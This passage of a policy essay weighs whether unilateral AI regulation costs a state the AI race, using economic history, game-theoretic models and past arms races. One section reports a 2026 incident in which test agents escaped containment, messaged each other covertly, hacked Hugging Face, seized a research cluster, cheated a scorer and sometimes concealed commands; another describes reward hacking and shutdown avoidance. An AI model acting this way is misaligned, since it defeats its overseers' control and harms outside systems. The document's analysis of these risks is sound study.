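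Ding's evidence comes from past industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the new chemical industry, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding attributes this to its success in spreading machine-based manufacturing across many industries, for which it had a broad supply of mechanical engineers. A century later Japan led in consumer electronics and parts of the semiconductor industry, but it did not overtake the United States, which was better at getting computers into the rest of the economy. On this view, a country that wants to benefit from AI needs many competent engineers, and businesses willing to reorganise their work, more than it needs the best laboratory.

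If Ding is right, governments that fear losing to China are worrying about the wrong laws. If AI is like a superweapon, a cap on the computing power used in training could be disastrous, while a rule about AI in hospitals hardly matters. If power comes from widespread use, a year's delay at the most advanced laboratory might make little difference, and the hospital rule could matter more because it affects whether thousands of organisations adopt the technology. The rule might even increase adoption, if doctors are readier to use independently tested systems.

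The historical cases are few, however, and they concern economic leadership over decades. Unlike electricity, AI already does some research and may come to do much more. Defenders of the superweapon description can also accept nearly everything Ding says about adoption and reply that general-purpose technologies produce decisive weapons too. Steam power, for example, spread through British industry and also drove the gunboats that helped Britain defeat China in the First Opium War of 1839–42.

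That reply shows that the two descriptions are compatible, but not that a short lead would be decisive, because Britain had been industrialising for more than half a century by then. The defender also needs Aschenbrenner's claim that AI will pack decades of progress into a few years. Many specialists think this is possible. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, in which more than half the participants gave at least an even chance that technology would be developing more than ten times as fast within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. That forecast doesn't resolve Fearon's doubts about factories and armies.

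### AI as an agent

A government that wins a nuclear arms race ends up with more bombs than its rival. Rendall and colleagues argue that the winner of a race to superintelligence could instead be the superintelligence itself. Their concern is loss of control, where an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and the developers cannot stop or correct it. Katja Grace had argued against the arms-race comparison earlier, in a 2023 *Time* article titled "AI is not an arms race".

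Developers train a model by rewarding behaviour that seems to match what they want. The reward only approximates their aims, so a capable model may find unintended ways to earn it. Good behaviour in training also doesn't show what goals the model has, because many different goals can lead to the same behaviour. Testing is of limited help, because advanced models can often recognise a test and sometimes behave differently when they do.

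An AI system with the wrong goal could be dangerous without being conscious or hating anyone. Having more resources and staying switched on would help it achieve almost any goal, so it would have an incentive to acquire resources and prevent people from shutting it down. Rendall and colleagues think a superintelligence could avoid being shut down fairly easily, by copying itself across the internet or persuading people to leave it running.

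The likelihood of this is very uncertain. In the 2023 survey, 40 per cent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that by hypothesis we can't conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that something can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. That is a fair answer, but it gives no reason to think the probability is high, and their case for caution depends more on how much would be lost.

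Nuclear states also have a control problem, but it mostly concerns people. The United States developed permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, and shared information about them with the Soviet Union. These locks work partly because they only have to stop people, and not the weapon itself, from bypassing them.

### The Hugging Face incident

Until recently, most evidence for loss of control came from small experiments. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software weaknesses. The agents in the test (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

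*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives OpenAI's account. The company had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but they found a way to leave each other messages, reached the internet, and divided up the work of attacking outside systems. They obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face, and later gained full administrative control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. On 19 July, OpenAI discovered the attack through its security monitoring, although one of its teams had seen signs of unauthorised messages and internet access in late May.

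Three outside researchers from the AI-safety organisations METR and Redwood Research then spent six days investigating on OpenAI's premises, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). One of them, Ajeya Cotra, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that 1,200 agents communicated in this way and 700 of them worked together on the attack. The main message board collected more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

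No person told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The agents had already found a way to work out the answers to their test by cheating, so most of the attackers were not looking for those. According to their written reasoning, they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had reached each answer, and they wanted information that would help them fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores. Some agents wrote that the hacking was unethical and withdrew. Another hesitated, then went ahead after a fellow agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline.

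This is strong evidence against thinking of AI as equipment that does what its owner wants. OpenAI owned these models and had set their task, but still lost control of part of its own network to them. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also disclosed that summer that agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity tests, according to Ben Hayum's *Sovereign Agents*, a report for the think tank CNAS (Center for a New American Security).

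The incident doesn't show that the models had malicious goals of their own. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, quotes two specialists who disagree about whether to call them "rogue". Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey says they cheated to do what they were asked. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, accepts the word for conduct that went far beyond what OpenAI intended. Both descriptions fit the facts, but Hobbhahn's is the relevant one for a government deciding whether it could rely on such a system in a war, because an attack on the wrong target would be dangerous whatever the motive.

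The incident also does not show how the same models would behave with normal protections. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and the monitors that read a model's reasoning were not running on these tests. In a later test, the setup that OpenAI gives its customers made the models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. The company also calculates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. These are OpenAI's own figures, and it worked them out knowing what to look for. Still, they suggest that much of the failure was ordinary carelessness, which a duty to monitor tests could reduce. The carelessness also slowed OpenAI, which says the repairs have delayed its most advanced research.

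The distance from this incident to a takeover is hard to judge. Cotra writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, it "feels like it's more than 50% of the way", though this figure is an informed impression rather than a measurement. She worries that future agents could hide permanently inside an AI company, recruit later models and gain control as the company hands over more of its work. She found some early signs of concealment in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, where an agent had pretended to run one command while running another, though these were small and fairly obvious trials. The later steps, in which governments come to depend on compromised systems, have not happened.

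John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, was much less impressed, saying in Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’* that OpenAI advertises the danger of its technology to suggest that it is powerful and worth investing in. He spoke before the outside investigators published their findings, which make the incident hard to dismiss as publicity. His point about OpenAI's motives is still a reason to give their findings more weight than the company's wording.

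### A rival that is not afraid

Even if loss of control is a serious danger, a defender of the arms-race argument can reply that American fear won't stop a Chinese developer who doesn't share it. Rendall and colleagues concede much of this. They cite a 2020 count of 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. When many groups can each cause a disaster, the least cautious one may decide the outcome.

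The reply also applies to the United States. Lawfare quotes Hegseth's view that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is how well an AI system's goals match its owners'). A Chinese official reading this could reasonably conclude that the Americans were the rival who was not afraid of imperfect alignment.

Aschenbrenner argues that the danger is a reason to race. A country with a healthy lead could use part of it to make its systems safe, whereas a country only just ahead could not risk pausing. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes a government that wants to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. A law requiring developers to slow down at a certain level of danger would make a promise to do so more believable, but such a law would be unilateral regulation.

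The fear of losing control of AI might also spread to other governments. No government benefits when a rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has an incentive to share methods of preventing it, as the United States did with permissive action links. Shared methods would reduce the danger from a rival that keeps developing AI, but only if the rival uses them.

### The dispute over the label

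In 2015, prominent AI and robotics researchers warned in an open letter that a global arms race was "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons. Paul Scharre of CNAS quotes them in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) but disagrees, concluding from levels of military spending that there was no AI arms race. He still expected military competition in AI to bring dangers, including faster warfare and loss of human control. He also thought merely believing in an arms race could lead competitors to cut corners on testing and deploy unsafe systems.

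Military spending is a sensible test of an arms race in battleships, which only navies buy, but it works less well for AI because private companies do much of the relevant work, which never appears in a defence budget. Scharre's verdict also predates the rivalry over AGI. Schmid et al. (2025) later proposed "innovation race" as an alternative to "arms race". It suits a competition between companies and research systems better than a term taken from military procurement.

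Others object to the policy that the label encourages. When the presidential candidate Andrew Yang said in 2019 that the United States was losing the AI arms race to China, Pascal and Hwang replied in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race* (2019) that a mix of competition and cooperation would serve American interests better. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI development lacks the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. The United States has even loosened its export controls to let Nvidia sell some powerful chips to China under certain conditions.

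The critics are right about most commercial AI, and Scharre's fear about cut corners applies whatever the rivalry is called. But dropping the term "arms race" doesn't clearly strengthen the case for regulating alone. In an arms race, each side builds because the other does, so restraint by one would remove some of the other's reason to continue. In an innovation race, Chinese companies would keep building for their customers whatever Washington did. The United States would then have less to fear from coming second, but China would also be less likely to follow its example.

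## When a state that regulates alone loses, and when it gains

Whether a country loses by regulating alone depends on whether its rival keeps developing advanced AI, and that may depend on what the country does. Game theory is the study of choices like these, where each side's best move depends on the other's. By putting numbers on winning, losing and catastrophe, we can use its models to work out which beliefs would make regulating alone a mistake, though the models leave out almost everything about real governments.

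### A worked game

Suppose two states are developing advanced AI, and each must choose to regulate its developers or to race. Winning outright is worth 1, and an equal share of the benefits is worth 0.5. Losing is worth −*L*, so *L* = 0 means the loser is no worse off than before, and *L* = 1 means losing is as bad as winning is good. A catastrophe that strikes both states, such as a loss of control, is worth −*C*.

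The figures in this example are illustrative, and some of the conclusions change when the figures do. The risk of catastrophe is 2 per cent if both states regulate, 10 per cent if only one races and 20 per cent if both race. If there is no catastrophe, two regulators share the benefits equally, a lone racer always beats a regulator, and two racers are equally likely to win.

The table gives our average payoff for each pair of choices.

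| | The rival regulates | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We regulate | 0.49 − 0.02*C* | −0.9*L* − 0.1*C* |
| We race | 0.9 − 0.1*C* | 0.4 − 0.4*L* − 0.2*C* |

If both states race, for example, there is an 80 per cent chance of avoiding a catastrophe, and we are then equally likely to win or lose. That contributes 0.8 × (0.5 − 0.5*L*), or 0.4 − 0.4*L*. The 20 per cent chance of catastrophe subtracts 0.2*C*.

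If the rival regulates, we would gain 0.41 by racing (0.9 − 0.49) and suffer an extra 0.08*C* from the added risk. Racing is therefore our best reply if *C* is below 5.125 (0.41 ÷ 0.08). The harm of losing does not affect this threshold, because we would not lose either way.

If the rival races, racing too raises the risk of catastrophe from 10 to 20 per cent, which lowers our expected payoff by 0.1*C*. But it also gives us a chance of winning and makes losing less likely, which raises our expected payoff by 0.4 + 0.5*L*. Racing is our best reply if *C* is below 4 + 5*L*.

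Whether a state is tempted to race when the other regulates thus depends on the first threshold, 5.125, and whether it is afraid to regulate when the other races depends on the second, 4 + 5*L*. Together, the two thresholds produce four kinds of game.

| Size of *C* | If *L* = 0 | If *L* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 4 to 5.125 | Chicken | Prisoner's dilemma |
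| 5.125 to 9 | Regulating is always best | Stag hunt |
| Above 9 | Regulating is always best | Regulating is always best |

### What each game implies for acting alone

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer joint restraint to a race. With *L* = 1 and *C* = 4, the two states get 0.41 each if both regulate and −0.8 each if both race. The arms-race argument is correct in this game, because a state that regulates while its rival races gets −1.3, which is 0.5 less than if it also raced, even though regulating halves the risk of catastrophe.

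The arms-race argument is correct here, even though a catastrophe is four times as bad as losing, because racing cuts the chance of defeat from 90 to 40 per cent and raises the chance of catastrophe only from 10 to 20 per cent.

Chicken takes its name from a contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. With *L* = 0 and *C* = 4.5, a state facing a racer gets −0.45 if it regulates and −0.5 if it races too, so it does better to regulate. But each state would still rather be the lone racer, who gets 0.45. If one government passes its law first, its rival can take that position, so both have a reason to delay and to look reckless. The game is chicken only if losing does fairly little harm. Once *L* exceeds 0.225, the two thresholds change places, and the game for values between them is a stag hunt.

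The stag hunt comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, though any of them can catch a hare alone. Each side prefers restraint if it is confident that the other will also hold back. With *L* = 1 and *C* = 7, regulating gains us 0.15 if the rival regulates and loses us 0.2 if the rival races, so it is worthwhile if we think the rival is more than 57 per cent likely to regulate (0.2 ÷ 0.35). This threshold rises to 81 per cent with *C* = 6 and falls to 30 per cent with *C* = 8.

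A state can gain by regulating first in a stag hunt. If the rival sees that our law is binding before it decides, its best reply is to regulate too, and we each get 0.35 rather than the −1.4 of a mutual race. In a prisoner's dilemma, the rival would race anyway, so the same law would achieve nothing.

Whether we lose or gain by regulating alone depends on the rival's estimate of *C* as well as ours. A rival that puts *C* at 3 will race whatever we do. If we put it at 7, we would then regret regulating. If we put it at 10, we would still be right to regulate, but only by a small margin, since our payoff would be −1.9 from regulating and −2.0 from racing. A country that is right to regulate even against a racing rival doesn't need a treaty to justify its law, but it would gain a great deal from one.

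The thresholds also depend heavily on the risks. If every risk were a tenth as large, so that a mutual race carried a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe, the threshold of 5.125 would rise to about 61, and with *L* = 1 the threshold of 9 would rise to 99. Two people who agree on how bad a catastrophe would be and how bad it would be to lose can therefore still disagree about regulating alone, because one thinks a catastrophe is much less likely.

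The game treats regulation as all-or-nothing and assumes that a state that regulates always loses to one that races. These assumptions fit a pause or a strict cap on computing power better than a testing requirement. Suppose a lighter rule lowered our chance of winning against a racer from 50 to 45 per cent and reduced the risk of catastrophe from 20 to 18 per cent. We should adopt it if *C* were above 1.55 + 2.55*L*. With *L* = 1, that threshold is 4.1, compared with 9 for strict regulation. So even where the game is a prisoner's dilemma for strict regulation, a state may gain by imposing light regulation alone.

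### Whether restraint by one state reduces the danger

In the worked game, a state that refuses to join a race reduces the risk from 20 to 10 per cent. The result depends heavily on this assumption. If the risk with one racer were 15 per cent, so that holding back removed only a quarter of the danger, racing would be the best reply to a racer for any *C* below 8 + 9*L*. With *L* = 1, this threshold rises from 9 to 17.

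In some models, one state's restraint removes none of the danger. In a RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) describe two countries that choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one with less attention to risk. The country that develops AGI first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. A country that keeps to the baseline pace while its rival accelerates comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both incur a loss *c*.

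The result is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating while its rival does not. For instance, if *A* = 10, *B* = 4 and *x* = 0.2, the gain is 1.8. The countries are then in a prisoner's dilemma if the shared cost is below 1.8. If it is above 1.8, they are in what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, where joint restraint and a joint race are both stable. This game has the same structure as the stag hunt.

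Because *c* is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, a country whose rival accelerates bears all of *c* whatever it does. Holding back lowers its chance of winning without reducing *c*. In this model, regulating alone therefore never benefits a country whose rival accelerates, even if *c* stands for human extinction. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the result could change if two accelerating countries created more risk than one.

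Which assumption is better depends on the danger. If any superintelligence is likely to escape control, however carefully people build it, one developer is enough to cause the disaster, and a second adds little risk. But if each developer has an independent 10 per cent chance of causing disaster, two developers create a 19 per cent chance, which is close to what the worked game assumes. Racing against a second developer may also make the first less careful.

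*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, interprets the RAND type of model more hopefully. It assumes that the first superintelligence settles the outcome, and that the value is zero if neither side builds one. If winning is worth *W*, losing control does harm *D*, and the winner loses control with probability *q*, a state gains by building alone only if (1 − *q*)*W* is greater than *qD*. The game is a stag hunt when *q* is greater than *W* ÷ (*W* + *D*), which is 10 per cent if losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good.

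The post is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who argued that AGI has no equivalent of nuclear deterrence. A state can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but people who fear losing control of AGI think that building it amounts to firing it. A state that has held back then has nothing to retaliate with. Ash concluded that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50 per cent. In the post's model, this conclusion holds only if losing control would be at most as bad as winning would be good.

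The post is also right that a greater fear of losing cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, since neither the crossover nor the 5.125 in the worked game depends on *L*. But fear of losing does make cooperation harder. With *C* = 7, raising *L* from 1 to 3 raises the confidence we need in the rival from 57 to 89 per cent. An argument by Aschenbrenner that the post quotes could therefore still hold. He thinks an arms-control agreement would be extremely unstable because either side could too easily "break out" and race to superintelligence. The post itself describes verification and assurance as the hard part.

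One commenter objected that *W* might be larger than the post implies, because fast progress could let an individual leader live more or less indefinitely instead of dying of old age. This is a problem for any model that treats a state as a single player, since the person who decides whether to race may have more to gain than the country does.

### Repeated choices

Governments don't make this decision once. Abraham and colleagues therefore extend their model to many rounds, in each of which AGI fails to arrive with probability *p*. Until it arrives, both countries earn interim returns from ordinary progress in AI. Suppose each country fixes its pace until AGI arrives. Joint restraint is stable if

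((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*) < *G*

where *G* is how much more a country earns per round under joint restraint than it would by accelerating alone. In the earlier example, with *c* = 0.9, the second bracket is also 0.9. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, *G* has to exceed only 0.1. If it has a 50 per cent chance, *G* has to exceed 0.9.

This is unreliable, because a country that accelerated alone might well earn more in the meantime, which would make *G* negative. The threat of retaliation is more promising. If each country will respond to any acceleration by accelerating permanently, and AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, joint restraint can last, provided that its interim returns are better than those of a joint race. Each country must also be able to notice when the other speeds up.

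Abraham and colleagues assume that the chance of AGI is the same in every round, but say it may change in practice. If it rises, their conditions become harder to meet, because there are fewer future rounds in which to punish cheating. Agreement would then be easiest while the danger still seemed remote and hardest just before AGI arrived. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND paper, adds risks that accumulate on the way to AGI, including misuse and proliferation, and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation.

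### How a lead affects caution

In practice a state can give up more or less safety for speed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice as a race between teams. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability *s*, the winning team's safety level, and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

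A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* is the enmity between the teams, which ranges from 0, where teams don't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The paper leaves out higher values, so it excludes by assumption the view that losing to a rival would be worse than a disaster.

If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leading team's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. For example, if the leader is 0.2 ahead of the runner-up and the enmity is 0.5, its safety level is 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

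A safety level of 0.4 is the highest the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. To overtake, the runner-up would have to make up the 0.2 gap by cutting its own safety level to just below 0.2, for a payoff of about 0.2. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability 0.4 and the runner-up then gets 0.5, so its average payoff is also 0.2. If the leader raised its safety level to 0.5, the runner-up could overtake with a level just below 0.3, and would get about 0.3 instead of the 0.25 it would get by staying behind.

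The formula supports part of Aschenbrenner's case for a healthy lead. A leader whose advantage is at least as large as the enmity can take every precaution and still win. But raising the enmity from 0.5 to 1 would halve the leader's safety in the example, so politicians who describe second place as ruin may make the race more dangerous if their rivals come to think the same way.

Armstrong and colleagues have the teams choose at the same time, so their model can't represent a law that binds one side before the other decides. Suppose there are two teams and a law commits the leader in the example to complete safety. The runner-up can then overtake with a safety level just below 0.8 and has no reason to take more risk than that, so the chance of disaster falls from 60 to about 20 per cent. The leader loses the race but gets half the value of an 80 per cent chance of success, or 0.4, the same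 as it would have got by racing.

A leader ahead by only 0.1 would do better by regulating, with a payoff of 0.45 rather than 0.2, because the rival can also be more careful once it no longer has to beat someone who is cutting corners. This depends on moderate enmity. At *e* = 1, the leader would get no benefit from the rival's success, so the law would leave it with nothing. The result also assumes that the rival believes the law and responds by being more careful instead of taking a bigger lead.

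### The danger of knowing who is ahead

The most surprising finding of Armstrong and colleagues is that the race is always safest if no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The table applies their formulas to the case where *μ* = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | No information | Each team knows only its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
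| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

*Chance of disaster*

A team that knows nothing about capabilities has to choose one safety level for every situation it might face. Once it learns that its own capability is low, or that a rival is close behind, it has a particular reason to take risks. Enmity and the importance of capability determine whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's. It is safer for them to know only their own when enmity is at its maximum and capability matters more than it does in the table.

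Adding teams usually makes matters worse, as it does in every column here. An exception occurs when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take risks, and adding teams makes a weak one less likely to win. The paper's main advice on the number of teams is to encourage them to merge.

In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to the no-information case, because organisations knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. That is less true now that companies publish test results for each new model, though governments still struggle to tell who is ahead. The finding suggests that some of this uncertainty may be useful. It doesn't follow that governments should withhold information from each other, since Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can prevent the trust an agreement needs. A government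 that overestimates its rival may also skimp on safety in a race it is winning comfortably.

### When a laggard catches up, and when safety help backfires

A law that slows the leader lets the laggard close the gap. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, with full information, the smaller gap makes the leader less careful. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives a more complicated answer, using a model in which states can wait to use a technology until they have learned how to reduce its risks. If hostility is only moderate, or the laggard has little chance of winning with what it has, the laggard does not use the risky technology until it has caught up, so closing the gap adds to the danger.

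But if the states are highly hostile and the laggard is not far behind, the laggard may gamble on a technology it doesn't yet know how to use safely. In that case, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up. If a law leaves a country only slightly behind its rival, the danger may therefore come from the country that passed it. A government might regulate while it has a comfortable lead, fall slightly behind, panic, and repeal all its regulations.

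The same work is relevant to whether states should share safety methods, as the United States did with the locks on its nuclear weapons. *Safety Not Guaranteed* warns of risk compensation, where people take more risks because an activity has become safer. When competitors are holding back from the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer may do less good than expected, or even make things worse.

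The worked game shows how this could happen. With *L* = 1 and *C* = 7, two states that trust each other will both regulate, and the risk of catastrophe is 2 per cent. Suppose a new safety method reduces the risk from 10 to 6 per cent if one state races, and from 20 to 12 per cent if both do. Each state now does better by racing whatever the other does, so the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Both race, and the risk rises from 2 to 12 per cent even though racing is safer than before.

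If *C* were 4, both states would have been racing from the start, and the same method would reduce the risk from 20 to 12 per cent. Bitter rivals are more likely to be racing already, so help with safety may be more useful between them than between states that are holding back out of caution. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *notes on risk compensation* similarly saw no sign that people were holding back much on AI for the sake of safety, and thought that safety work would be purely good in that case.

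*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcement because both sides prefer to keep it. But when technological dominance is highly rewarding, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two sides falls within a certain range.

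### The Manhattan trap

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reply that the assumptions behind such a race also make it self-defeating. A state will want to race only if it believes that the first superintelligence will give its owner a decisive military advantage and that rival states understand this. Katzke and Futerman accept both beliefs for the sake of argument and derive three dangers from them.

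The most immediate danger is war. If superintelligence would leave China at America's mercy, China has a strong reason to attack the American project before it is finished. Katzke and Futerman think a limited attack, perhaps with cyberweapons or conventional missiles, might seem less dangerous to China than waiting. They cite a war game about such a race in which states that fell behind regularly turned to direct military conflict.

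China might not attack, for one of three reasons, but each weakens the case for racing. It might not have realised what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have nobody to race. The United States might keep its project secret, but that is hard when the project needs enormous data centres. Or China might expect to win, but then the race would be close, and either side could lose it by being careful. Chinese spies might also steal the results, which would erase the American lead. If they can't, China has more reason to attack.

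The race also makes losing control of AI more likely and more harmful. A superintelligence that could defeat every army would be correspondingly dangerous if it escaped control. AI would probably have to improve extremely quickly to give one state such an advantage before others caught up, and such rapid progress would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it.

Winning the race would also be dangerous, because whoever controlled a weapon that could defeat China could probably overpower Congress too. Katzke and Futerman argue that a rushed, secret project would put this power in the hands of a few people and so endanger the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

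They conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", their term for a stag hunt. Each state would rather hold back and will race only if it expects the other to. According to Abraham and colleagues, *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, also analyses when cooperation would be stable. The two wrote the "triple risk" paper with a third author.

The argument works well against someone who says that superintelligence would conquer the world and then treats building it as an ordinary industrial project. It is less successful as a proof that racing is self-defeating. The assumptions imply that the three dangers exist, but not that they are large, and Katzke and Futerman deliberately take no position on how likely a loss of control is. A state that thought each danger had a 1 per cent chance of occurring could accept the whole analysis and still want to race.

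Their assumption about what states know is also broader than necessary. China could fully understand the military value of superintelligence while dismissing the danger of losing control of it. That combination is enough to start a race, and it is the one American advocates of racing fear. The concentration of power also doesn't deter everyone equally. An autocrat or an elected leader who expected to control the system might count it as a benefit.

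### Why a state might race anyway

Katzke and Futerman give an example of a state that races although it knows the danger. In their example, the United States is close to building superintelligence and believes that doing so carries a 10 per cent chance of a loss of control that threatens human survival. If it holds back, it expects a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, ending in either a loss of control or Chinese domination. A government that considers Chinese domination as bad as a loss of control will build the system.

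This choice is rational, given its premises. They answer that an agreement could change the 20 per cent. On these numbers, restraint would be the better choice for the United States only if the agreement brought the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10 per cent, assuming that success would bring no benefit except safety from China. If success would also bring wealth or power, the agreement would have to reduce that chance further.

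The result in this example also depends heavily on treating domination and extinction as equally bad. Katzke and Futerman do this because they assume that states care above all about their own survival. In the worked game, this means setting *L* equal to *C*. Racing is then the best reply to a racer for every positive *C*, because the threshold 4 + 5*L* is always higher than *C*. If *C* is above 5.125, both states still prefer joint restraint to racing, but neither should regulate alone if it is sure that the other will race. The argument therefore strongly supports seeking a joint limit, but gives much less support to acting without one.

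Some people reject the comparison. Before the first atomic test, physicists discussed whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and Arthur Compton later said that it would have been better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. For someone with Compton's view, *C* is vastly greater than *L*, and regulating alone can be right even when the rival races. A government that acted on this view would be accepting possible subjection for its citizens to reduce a risk to everyone, which would be unusual.

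Treating the two outcomes as equally bad also means that a state needs more trust in its rival than Katzke and Futerman suggest. They argue that the worse a race would be compared with joint restraint, the less certain a state has to be that its rival is cooperating, so checks on an agreement could be far from perfect. But on their assumption, cooperating alone gets worse too. With *L* and *C* both at 7 in the worked game, a state would need to be about 96 per cent confident that its rival was cooperating. However large *L* and *C* became, that figure would never fall below 83 per cent.

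The confidence a state needs would fall if racing were much more dangerous. If a lone racer had a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and two racers had an 80 per cent chance, a state would need only about 19 per cent confidence. These odds are probably closer to what Katzke and Futerman have in mind, since they count war and the end of democracy as well as the loss of control. A reader who doubts that racing is nearly that dangerous has no reason to accept their conclusion that imperfect checks would be enough.

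A state that fears being left behind can also make its restraint conditional. Katzke and Futerman suggest that one side could credibly commit to cooperate if the other does. In domestic law, this might be a training cap that lapses if the government finds that a rival has exceeded the same limit. Such a law could work even in a prisoner's dilemma. With *L* = 1 and *C* = 4, the rival could no longer race alone for 0.5. It would have to choose between joint restraint, worth 0.41, and a joint race, worth −0.8.

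The rival has to believe that we would start racing if it broke the limit. Suppose we noticed late and had to begin from behind. On the same numbers, and with the same 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, joining the race would still be better for us than continuing to regulate if we had at least a 19 per cent chance of winning. Below that, the threat would not be credible, because carrying it out would make us worse off.

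## Arms races from battleships to missiles

A game-theoretic model can show whether a state should regulate if its rival races, but predicting that the rival will race requires other evidence. People who say "if we don't build it, they will" are making that prediction about AI. Leaders made the same prediction in four twentieth-century arms races, and archives and memoirs have since revealed much about what their rivals were actually doing.

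### British and German battleships, 1906–1914

Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought* in February 1906. It was faster than earlier battleships and had ten 12-inch guns where they had four, which made them all obsolete, including those in Britain's own large fleet. Admiral Fisher, who pushed the design through, argued that other navies were about to build such ships anyway. He was right, and the best evidence is that the United States and Japan had both committed themselves to similar ships in 1905. But Germany did not start its first until July 1907.

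The British then greatly overestimated how fast Germany was building. In March 1909 the navy minister told Parliament that Germany might have 17 of the new capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers) by the spring of 1912. It had nine by then. The Admiralty wanted to build six ships in 1909, and Winston Churchill and other economisers in the cabinet wanted four, but "we finally compromised on eight", Churchill recalled in his memoir *The World Crisis*.

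In the most intense years of the race, Britain launched 29 capital ships and Germany 17, according to the historian John Maurer (2014). Germany's naval budget almost doubled, and Britain's grew by over 40 per cent. The British government had trimmed its programme before the 1909 scare, but Germany passed a law in 1908 that raised its building rate to four capital ships a year.

Churchill took charge of the navy in 1911. On 18 March 1912 he told Parliament that Britain would build two capital ships for every one that Germany added to its programme. He also proposed a "naval holiday" in which Britain would give up five ships if Germany gave up the three it planned for 1913. Mental Floss' *World War I Centennial* recounts that four days later the German chancellor presented the Reichstag with a plan for three additional dreadnoughts.

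Kaiser Wilhelm replied to Churchill's first offer that such an arrangement was possible only between allies. Churchill renewed the offer twice in 1913, proposing to drop or delay four British ships if Germany did the same with two of its own. In February 1914 Admiral Tirpitz, the German navy minister, told a Reichstag committee that he had read of the latest proposal only in the newspapers and that Germany would also reject a formal offer.

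The Germans suspected a trick, with some reason, because a pause would have preserved Britain's lead. Tirpitz also feared that the holiday would appeal to parties other than the Social Democrats, who opposed a larger fleet and had become the largest party in the Reichstag in 1912. Churchill's motives were mixed. He needed the votes of Liberals who hated naval spending, and in May 1914 he admitted privately that he did not expect an agreement. Maurer adds that the Conservatives, senior diplomats and the king all disliked the idea. The three offers are therefore good evidence that Germany's leaders would have kept building, but they don't show how Germany would have treated an offer made by a united British government through diplomatic channels.

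Britain kept its lead until war began in August 1914. The two battle fleets fought only one major engagement, at Jutland in 1916, and it was indecisive. Germany had built its fleet to gain influence over Britain, but the fleet did much to push Britain towards France and Russia.

### Richardson's equations

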